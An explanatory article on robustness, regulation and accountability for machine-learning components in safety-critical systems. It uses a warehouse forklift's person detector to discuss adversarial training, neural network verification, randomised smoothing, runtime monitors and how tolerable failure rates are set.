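# Machine-learning robustness, regulation and accountability in safety-critical systems

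## What are robustness, regulation and accountability in safety-critical machine learning?

In machine learning, engineers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Such models now help steer vehicles, read medical scans and watch for people near heavy machines, where a wrong output can kill somebody. Robustness is, roughly, the ability to keep working acceptably when conditions differ from the ones the builders planned for. Engineers have their own methods for improving it. Legislatures, regulators, courts and standards committees can also improve it by influencing the people who build and run the machines. People disagree about how far the engineers' work depends on these institutions, partly because they use terms loosely.

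### A forklift that brakes for people

A forklift truck in a warehouse might have a camera at the front that sends images to a model. The model checks many times a second whether a person is in the truck's path, and the truck brakes if the model detects one.

Similar devices are already on the market. Forkliftaction's *Yale launches new pedestrian awareness system* (2025) describes a camera that detects pedestrians up to 4.9 metres away and alerts the driver. Transport Journal reported on a similar system from the manufacturer Hyster that can also slow the truck gradually while the driver keeps control. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites that stops when an obstacle appears in its path and does not move again until an operator restarts it. Its builders tried a stereo camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and judged the lidar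 safer because it has a wider field of view.

The truck is a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Other examples are aircraft flight controls, train brakes and radiation therapy machines. The truck's person detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. The code that applies the brake is ordinary software. An engineer can write a one-sentence specification for this code, such as "when the detector reports a person, brake within a set number of milliseconds", and check the code against it. A specification states what a component must do and under which conditions.

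Nobody can do the same for the detector, because nobody can describe in pixels what a person looks like. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describe their camera system, which halts a robot arm when a worker comes near. They call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is out of reach, which also makes the result hard to test. In practice the training data serve as the specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, conclude that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

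Engineers can write down the operational design domain, the conditions (weather, place, speed and so on) in which the system has to work. Kurzidem and colleagues included light levels, airborne dust and the workers' walking speed in theirs. A learned component is not guaranteed to work even within these conditions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, points out that a model with no errors on its training images may still err on the next image it receives. Existing methods also have trouble telling whether a new image resembles the training data, and engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting the model's internals.

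### Three senses of robustness

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, complain that researchers use "robustness" either very narrowly or without explaining what they mean. Their own definition has four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

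d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target, and "do" means that somebody sets the modifier to m. For the forklift, T might be the share of people the model detects, M the lighting, D every level from 50 to 500 lux, and α one percentage point. A model meets the definition if it detects 99% of people under its usual lamps and at least 98% at every level in that range. This doesn't guarantee anything about its performance at 30 lux or when people's clothing changes.

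Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, use much the same idea of robustness, performance that stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes of input. The question "Robust against what?", from the textbook chapter *Safety*, therefore needs an answer whenever a model is called robust.

The formula measures change, so a model that misses half of all people in every light would pass as robust. Freiesleben and Grote answer that the analysis only makes sense once a model does well in ordinary conditions. For safety work, it is simpler to include that requirement in the definition and define robustness as the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs, surroundings or parts of the system depart from what the designers expected. This definition covers three rather different abilities.

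Natural changes, such as aging lamps, dusty lenses and people putting on winter coats, can make the data a model meets in use differ from the data it trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift, and even safety clothing can cause one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested three cars that brake automatically for pedestrians (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The researchers drove each car at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy in the dark and under two levels of added light. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs, much like a road worker's outfit, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at any light level. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, when it slowed by more than 80%. The Honda had earned a good rating in the institute's standard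 night test, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers.

*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motorists' association AAA, found something similar with four other cars. In daylight, high-visibility clothing did no harm. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Neither test examined the cars' software, so the results cannot show whether a learned component or some other part was at fault. They are still worrying for a warehouse full of people in reflective vests.

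**Deliberate manipulation.** An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A few well-placed stickers can make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a change too faint to see made one well-known image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. In the warehouse, the equivalent might be a jacket with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that safety does not require resistance to every conceivable trick, since people can be fooled too. On this view, safety depends on how likely an attack is where the model is used, and keeping attackers away from the system may do as much as hardening the model. The argument is convincing for a truck behind a locked gate but weaker for a car on a public road, where anybody can put a sticker on a sign.

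Robustness also depends on whether the whole system stays safe when a part fails, such as whether a truck still stops if the lens cracks, a cable works loose or the model misses someone. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) covers such failures by sorting weaknesses into those of data, algorithms and systems. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a design for an orchard robot in which a safety controller checks camera and lidar results against each other. If one channel finds a person within four metres and the vest detector finds no vest, the controller can treat the mismatch as a reason to stop. The designers also proposed bumpers, radar and wireless stop buttons, and advised against one of their own camera classifiers because it had worked poorly in the field. Kurzidem and colleagues use three cameras at different angles, plus a conventional motion detector for cases where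 the learned detector fails.

A truck can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A detector trained on thousands of images with dust, glare and vests may cope with all of them, yet miss the man in the patterned jacket. A detector hardened against such patterns may still miss people when half the lamps go out. Either detector is useless if grease smears the truck's only camera and the truck has no fallback. A mediocre detector may do little damage if a laser scanner stops the truck when the detector misses someone.

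### Accuracy and safety

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set, which usually comes from the same source as the training images. Freiesleben and Grote treat it as necessary for robustness but insufficient, because it describes performance in a static environment. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of test set. Kurzidem and colleagues filled theirs with hard cases, such as half-hidden workers and people completely covered by their clothing, and their system missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people in it, about one in four. It had trouble with a person bending to tie a shoe and another carrying a large box, among other cases. The system would presumably have scored much higher on pictures of people standing upright, but that score would have been less useful to a warehouse manager.

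Safety is a property of the truck in its warehouse, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context. They consider a system safe when its risk is below that level. Accuracy and robustness affect how often the detector errs, but they do not determine what happens after an error.

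Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then another 1.5 seconds to stop, covering 2.5 metres in total. In that time, a worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed that Kurzidem and colleagues planned for, covers 3.2 metres. The camera must therefore detect the worker from at least 5.7 metres away. If it reaches only 4.9 metres, the alarm comes too late however good the model is. A very slow truck whose bumper cuts the motor on contact might be safe with a much worse model.

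The chapter *Safety* makes the same point with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thickening the walls of a gas tank makes it less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve may do more good. Similarly, if a warehouse buys a better detector and then lets its trucks drive faster, the collisions that still happen will be worse.

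### Rules, and who answers for what

Regulation here means legally binding requirements that a public authority can enforce. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets such rules for workplaces, and in the European Union, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines. A standard is an agreed technical document, such as one on how to test a sensor that detects people. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or an accredited body that a product meets set requirements. Tambon and colleagues stress that a third party gives this assurance in writing, so a manufacturer's own test report does not count.

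Risk governance is the broader set of arrangements by which an organisation or a society identifies risks and decides which to accept. It includes both a warehouse company's weekly review of near misses and a parliamentary debate on driverless trucks. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain what happened and bear the consequences. It can take the form of liability (the legal duty to compensate for harm), dismissal or the loss of a licence.

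Several parties share the work.

| Who | Part in the forklift case |
|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the person detector and states the conditions it can handle |
| Integrator | Builds detector, camera and brake into a truck and analyses the hazards of the whole |
| Operator | Runs the warehouse, sets speeds, keeps lenses clean and trains drivers |
| Standards body | Brings experts together to agree on tests and design rules, without power to compel |
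| Regulator | Sets legal duties, inspects and can order changes |
| Court | Decides after an accident who broke a duty and who pays |

The divisions are less clear in practice than in a table. If the truck hits a worker in a reflective vest, the developer may point to a stated limit on clothing, the integrator may never have passed that limit on, and the operator may have made the vests compulsory. Sectors also differ in when the regulator gets involved. According to the National Academies, the US aviation authority usually gets involved early in developing a safety system, while the road vehicle authority more often does so near the end. Most sectors require manufacturers or operators to test and re-certify a system after a change, which takes more work when the developer keeps retraining the model.

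### What "without outside demands" could mean

An outside demand is any pressure on the builders that does not come from their own engineering judgement, such as laws, customers' contracts, insurers' terms and published ratings. The claim that engineers can secure robustness without such demands splits into three claims, and a person may accept one and reject another.

To define "robust enough" with the formula above, someone must choose a domain and a tolerance. Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. This is a safety objective, the highest rate of a given failure that people accept for a system, and the team took it from an industrial standard after a risk assessment. A competent team could perhaps have reached a defensible figure alone, but the National Academies think that setting a tolerable risk requires discussion among engineers, companies,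 regulators and the public.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system, and a safety case sets them out in a structured form for a stated use. The same person detector shows how a safety argument can look complete when it isn't. It missed a quarter of the people in single frames. If errors in each frame are independent, the probability of missing someone nine times running is 0.2518 to the ninth power, about four in a million, which is below the limit. Kurzidem and colleagues say this works only if the errors are independent, but they can be correlated, because a worker tying a shoelace stays bent over for all nine frames. Four in a million is also a chance per encounter, while the limit is a rate per hour, so the two can be compared directly only if people enter the danger zone about once an hour. At three encounters an hour, the detector is over the limit.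 This raises the question of whether the team or somebody outside it should be responsible for noticing such problems.

Builders may not achieve or maintain robustness unless someone requires it. Even when they know how, it may cost more than a company wants to spend. The tools for assessing robustness also often stop being maintained. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools and found that on 21 January 2026 only five were active; 22 had seen no code changes for 180 days, and one was archived. An inactive tool may still run, but the study estimates that half of the tools became inactive within about three years and five months, which is shorter than the working life of a forklift. Some systems have improved. AAA found that cars avoided the dummy in 60% of its night tests in 2025, against none in 2019, though these figures come from one scenario at one speed and don't show why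 the systems improved. IIHS says carmakers are working on night performance in response to its ratings. If so, published ratings are providing outside pressure to improve.

Where the engineering is missing, regulation can still prohibit certain uses of machine learning, as the National Academies note some safety standards do. It can also require cages, light barriers and slow machines, which protect workers but reduce output. A third option is to set a goal without specifying a method. The machinery standards that Kurzidem and colleagues reviewed apply the same requirements to learned components as to conventional software, with little guidance on how to meet them. A law could require the forklift's detector to find every person in any light and any clothing. Developers might respond with better detectors, or with documents that nobody can back with evidence.

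## How far can engineering methods alone make a learned component robust?

Engineers can train a model on attacks against it, prove facts about its behaviour, and build a machine that stays safe when the model makes a mistake. Researchers have developed many of these methods through public leaderboards and voluntary competitions, and some proofs that once took days now take seconds. However, all the methods need a specification, which is the hardest part to supply for a component such as the forklift's person detector.

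### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. For each training image, the computer works out how the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its answer is) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and repeats this several times, never letting a pixel value stray more than a fixed amount, ε, from the original. The computer then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it gives the right answer on the altered image too. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

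min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, f_θ the model and L the loss. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no value in the image changes by more than ε.

The method works. It is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that accuracy on attacked images rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard now reaches 75.28%, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. On ImageNet, with larger photographs and a thousand classes, the record is 62.12% at a smaller ε of 4 steps. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so it seems that progress on this test has slowed or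 research has moved elsewhere.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with normally trained ones, and none matched the best normal model on these images. The fairest comparison is between models with the same architecture, and on ImageNet the adversarially trained ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. In a warehouse behind a locked gate, such a model would be less accurate every day in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come.

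More computing power may not close the remaining gap. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it helps adversarial training less than normal training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. People also score about 90% on these images, because roughly one attack in ten changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. Limiting each pixel's change to 8 steps is therefore an imperfect way to define what a model should withstand, even on this simple test. Models that withstand such attacks also don't necessarily sort images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined 21 robust ImageNet models.

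Another weakness of these scores is that RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. The 75.28% is the share of images on which all four failed, and a stronger attack could lower it. Engineers need a proof to rule out every attack within the limit.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a range of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool must prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or find a counterexample. Testing cannot prove that the condition always holds, since even a small range contains far too many inputs to try.

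A toy network shows how it works. Suppose the input x is a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and the network reports a person when its output is above zero. It has two neurons of the common type called ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output = 1.5 − a − b

The tool first works out bounds for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 at once, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is zero and the output is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is zero and the output is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every value of x, so the network always reports a person. Tools that take this approach, called branch and bound, keep splitting until they have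 settled every case or run out of time. With n neurons that could be on or off, there may be as many as 2ⁿ cases, so good bounds are important.

The best-known test case for verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification program, and tried it on ten properties of these networks. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

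The usual version of the test has 186 queries, each of which checks one property of one network. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, so in about a quarter of the queries the network violates the property for at least one input. Finding these violations is useful, but somebody still has to retrain the network or restrict its use.

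Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are physical quantities. "Straight ahead and approaching" corresponds to a range of angles and headings. The same is true of another benchmark in the competition, a set of networks from Collins Aerospace that predict an aircraft component's remaining working life. Seven tools settled all 62 queries about them. Collins proposed the benchmark partly because certification authorities require strong evidence before they approve such products, so their demands influenced even this engineering research.

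There is no such description of a person in terms of pixels. For image networks, the tools therefore mostly check a substitute property, which is whether the network's answer for a given photograph stays the same when any or all of its pixels change slightly. The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, a tool from the University of Illinois and its partners that won both the 2025 and 2026 competitions. "Settled" means that the tool proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit.

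| Network | What the tool had to check | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Rules for avoiding other aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | Detector still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 |
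| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | No pixel value changes by more than 1 step in 255 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object classifiers, up to 7.4 million parameters | Camera moves or turns very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million parameters | Pixel changes of several sizes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, and the VGG16 result now qualifies that statement. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers, a newer type of network, are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, and the benchmark's designers had already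 removed layers to make them easier to verify. The winning tool still left 77 of the 200 queries about them unresolved. The YOLO detector was also simplified, by replacing its core with a much smaller network.

The ranges are also small. In the indoor benchmark, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a forklift's camera moves whenever the truck rolls over a joint in the floor.

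Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 networks trained with one of the leading methods. With ε at 8 steps, the better of the two classified 57% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer stable for 35%. The leaderboard's best model scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75% under attack with the same ε. It is far better in ordinary use, but the evidence for its robustness is that four attacks failed, not a proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training for a property and proving it as two parallel pipelines, of which only the second has a formal language for stating the property, so a team can train for a different property from the one it proves.

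Verifiers themselves have bugs. On the main benchmarks of 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A false report of a violation is easy to expose because the tool has to produce the offending input, but a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool can find a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any rival. However, the benchmark's designers had filtered out most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. A smaller problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the chip that runs the network rounds its numbers, which can change borderline answers.

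### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for large networks, but these guarantees are probabilistic. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the classifier works internally. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. This whole procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to it rather than to the original.

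The guarantee is a distance called the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which is the typical size of the noise added to each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. pA is the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Neither is known exactly, so the calculation uses a cautiously low estimate of pA and a cautiously high estimate of pB. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

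The formula follows from a limit on how fast an attacker can change the vote. Moving the image by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. In the worst case, the two become equal when r equals R, so the winner cannot change at any distance below R.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the detector reports "person" on at least 99% of the noisy copies, so that pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then

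R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The size of an alteration is measured as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. For this one image, the smoothed detector will still report a person after any alteration smaller than 1.16. Unlike a leaderboard score, this guarantee also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

A radius of 1.16 allows very little change in a real scene. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all of them change equally, each can change by only 0.003, less than one step on the 255-step scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the radius. If the warehouse lamps fade by 10%, a mid-grey image changes by about 19, some 17 times the certified radius. The detector may well still work under the faded lamps, but the certificate is no evidence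 that it will. The certificate also doesn't show that the detector's original answer was right. When the worker takes a step, the camera records a new image, which needs its own certificate.

The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because it rests on a sample. If the classifier gives the same answer for every noisy copy, it takes about 690 copies to conclude that pA is at least 0.99 with a one-in-a-thousand risk of error. With 10,000 copies, the radius grows only to about 1.6. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this risk makes the method unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image require too much computation. A truck that processes ten images a second would need up to several hundred thousand runs a second to certify every image.

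Both problems have partial remedies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster. LipNeXt avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's output can change. If moving the image by one unit can narrow the gap between the two highest scores by at most K, a gap of m guarantees the answer up to a distance of m/K. The method now extends to models with a billion parameters. Despite these gains in speed and scale, the guarantees still cover only changes within a certain distance of the original image, and fading lamps, dust and winter coats produce large changes by that measure.

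### Changes that nobody designed

Attack scores are comparable because everybody uses the same perturbation limit, ε. Natural changes have no common unit, and robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to another, so researchers report results for particular pairs of conditions. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained small traffic sign classifiers on German signs, then tested them on matching types of sign from Belgium and China. Ladner and colleagues report that the best model on German signs classified 96.5% of them correctly, compared with 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs. Its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones, although no one had tampered with the images. These networks date from 2023, and larger models with more varied training data may lose less accuracy.

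The National Academies distinguish three causes of distribution shift. The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain, or they may come from a simulator that differs from reality. Rare cases may also become common. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people who are standing and 25% of those who are crouching. If 2% of the people in a warehouse are crouching, it misses about 1.5% overall. During stocktaking, when 20% are crouching, it misses 5.8%, even though only the mix of postures has changed.

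Engineers can respond by collecting more data on crouching people, and this often helps. The National Academies recommend defining scenarios first, then gathering enough data to reach the accuracy each one needs. They also conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training sacrifices accuracy on rare events for accuracy on common ones. Somebody must decide which scenarios to include and how often a detector may fail in each. The next section discusses the second decision.

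Verification can cover natural changes in the input if a second model generates them. One competition benchmark joins a digit classifier to a network that draws slanted versions of each digit, and verification tools must show that the classifier reads every version correctly. Six tools settled all 72 queries. Such a proof covers whatever the generator can draw, so the generator, itself a learned component, serves as the specification. With a generator of winter coats, a team could prove something useful about the forklift, provided that the generated coats resemble those the workers wear.

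### Building a machine that tolerates errors

Engineers may do better to accept that the detector will fail and design the truck to handle the failure. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) treats detecting errors during operation as one of two routes to certification, alongside safer design of the model itself. A common technique scores how much each new image differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

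The threshold is difficult to set. If the truck processes ten images a second and the alarm goes off wrongly on 1% of them, there will be 2,880 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. A higher threshold reduces that number but lets more unfamiliar images through. Valentin notes that with simple methods, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap considerably, so no threshold separates them. It may also be unclear which inputs should count as unfamiliar. If the training data include reflective vests in daylight and ordinary clothes at night, a reflective vest at night could be considered either familiar or new. Valentin asks more generally whether a new combination of familiar features should trigger an alarm even when the model handles it well.

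The alarm can also miss some unfamiliar objects. According to the National Academies, deep networks learn only the features that their training task requires. An object that differs from familiar ones in other features can therefore go undetected. Engineers can test the alarm on known objects held back from training, but the result is valid only if the unfamiliar objects that the system later encounters resemble those in the test, and nobody can check that before the system goes into use.

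A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system against explicit rules while the system runs. It might slow the truck when a light meter reads below 50 lux, or reject an output in which a person vanishes between two images. Engineers can test or prove simple rules like these by conventional methods. Monitoring the whole operational design domain is harder. The National Academies give the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a motorway, but recognising fog may need another learned component, which makes its own errors.

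Redundant sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 100, independently, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If dust also blinds both sensors in one encounter in 1,000, both will miss the person at least once in 1,000 encounters, ten times as often. Engineers must also decide what happens when the sensors disagree. A truck that brakes when either sensor reports a person will make more unnecessary stops than one that waits for both, but it will hit fewer people.

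The strongest of these arrangements, often called a Simplex architecture, gives control to a simple, trusted program whenever the learned component might cause harm. On the forklift, the trusted program could brake for any object that the lidar detects within a certain distance, without having to recognise people. At 2 metres a second, the truck in the earlier example needs 5.7 metres to avoid a worker walking towards it. At 1 metre a second, with the same brakes, it needs about 2.9 metres. The program can compute this distance continuously, and engineers can verify the program like any other code. If the lidar works and the assumptions hold, the truck stops in time however bad the learned detector is.

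This is the best case for engineering alone, and for some machines it may be enough. But it still depends on assumptions that the engineers choose. The 5.7-metre distance is based on a walking worker, and it would rise to 10.5 metres for one running at 4 metres a second. The truck also has to drive right up to pallets to lift them, which it couldn't do if its program braked for every nearby object. If the engineers add an exception for pallets, the truck again needs something that can tell a pallet from a crouching person. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that switching to a traditional system at a safety threshold suits many applications but limits what the AI can do.

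It also requires a safe state to fall back on. A forklift can usually stop. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The National Academies suggest a milder response to uncertainty, such as slowing down and approaching an unknown object carefully until the camera can identify it. Engineers then have to specify the level of uncertainty that triggers this response and what speed is slow enough.

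### Cheaper proofs with AI

AI has already made verification tools easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University had the coding assistant Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries on the main benchmarks, against 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which has years of research behind it. None of Vibecheck's answers on those benchmarks were marked incorrect, while α,β-CROWN had one.

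If this continues, cost will become a weaker excuse for not verifying. Developers could repeat thousands of proofs each time they retrain a model, and small firms could afford verification that only specialists do now. Nobody would have to trust code that an AI wrote, because a separate, much simpler program could check each proof regardless of how it was found. Some researchers are working on verifiers that output proofs in a form such a program can check, and the competition's organisers want to require these proofs eventually.

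Proofs that take less work also allow more ambitious specifications. The competition's new specification language can express properties that involve several networks at once, and an AI system could help draft such properties from accident reports or a description of the warehouse. It might well suggest cases the engineers had missed, such as a worker carrying a mirror. But a proof can only establish that the detector meets the specification. If the specification lists fifty kinds of clothing, no verifier can determine whether those are enough or whether the warehouse should ban clothing that isn't on the list.

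## Who decides how robust is robust enough?

Somebody has to decide how often the forklift's detector may miss a person, and in which conditions. Any claim of robustness needs a range of conditions and a tolerated failure rate, and that rate determines how much risk particular people carry. How much risk other people should carry is not a purely technical matter, so engineers cannot fully define robustness by themselves.

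### Testing the argument

Even a mathematical proof involves a tolerated failure rate, which is zero. The tools that checked the ACAS Xu networks could prove that a network never gives a certain piece of bad advice, but somebody still had to choose the range of inputs. Zero is rarely achievable outside such small problems. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the British government calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions.

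Inferring the risk to people from failure rates is less secure. A truck with a good laser scanner may be safe even if its detector is poor, so the inference holds for the whole machine and only indirectly for the model.

An average failure rate can still hide a much higher risk to one group. Suppose a warehouse tolerates one missed person in 1,000 encounters, and one encounter in 100 involves a wheelchair user. A detector that misses one wheelchair user in 20 and one other person in 2,000 stays just within the limit, although wheelchair users face 100 times the risk. The British draft addresses this in one of its ten principles, which says that self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A single failure rate cannot show whether a system meets this principle, so somebody has to decide which groups to count separately.

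Technical calculation alone usually can't settle the right rate. An economist might propose improving the detector until preventing one more injury costs more than the injury itself, but someone must first put a price on an injury and decide to count the company's savings and the worker's injuries in the same sum. This argument fails only where the people who choose the risk also bear it, as when a farmer works alone with a robot in a fenced field.

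It therefore establishes only that somebody has to make a choice the engineering leaves open, not that a regulator must make it.

### From an aircraft to a neural network

Once someone has made that choice, engineers can use it to set requirements for a model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a safety objective for an aircraft and derives what a neural network has to achieve. The network looks for No Entry signs in video from a forward-facing camera, as part of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area it must not enter.

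The safety assessment rates the hazard, a missing warning, as minor because pilots are supposed to spot the signs themselves and the system is there in case they are distracted. American aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one in 1,000 hours. Engineers then divide this allowance among the system's parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine into a system failure. The share for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

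The network has several chances to see each sign. At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. Detection starts at 85 metres, which leaves a little over a second, and the design uses 12 images in that time. If the network finds the sign in at least six of them, the software confirms it. The system fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If every image is an independent trial with a probability p of a miss, then

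P(failure) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 12. The failure probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the failure probability down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the usual terms of machine learning, the network needs a recall (the share of signs it finds) of at least 0.9 per image.

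The next step is the size of the test. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average in a sample is likely to be from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/r) / (2t²)

Here t is the error the engineers tolerate in their estimate, and r is the chance they accept of a larger error. If t is 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and r is 0.001, they need 26,393 independent images. Halving t would quadruple that number.

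Pai says the requirements are too optimistic because the method leaves out false detections and misclassifications in single images. The method also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view looks like the sign and that no data get corrupted. Pai leaves robustness to altered images for future work.

The assumption of independence matters more than any of these. Successive images of one sign look much alike, and Pai concedes that they are not independent. In the extreme case, the network would find a given sign in all 12 images or in none. A recall of 0.9 would then mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance. Pai responds that the assumption only helps to write the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that a good score on 26,393 separate images doesn't show that the system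 meets its objective. Somebody also has to test the system on whole approaches to signs.

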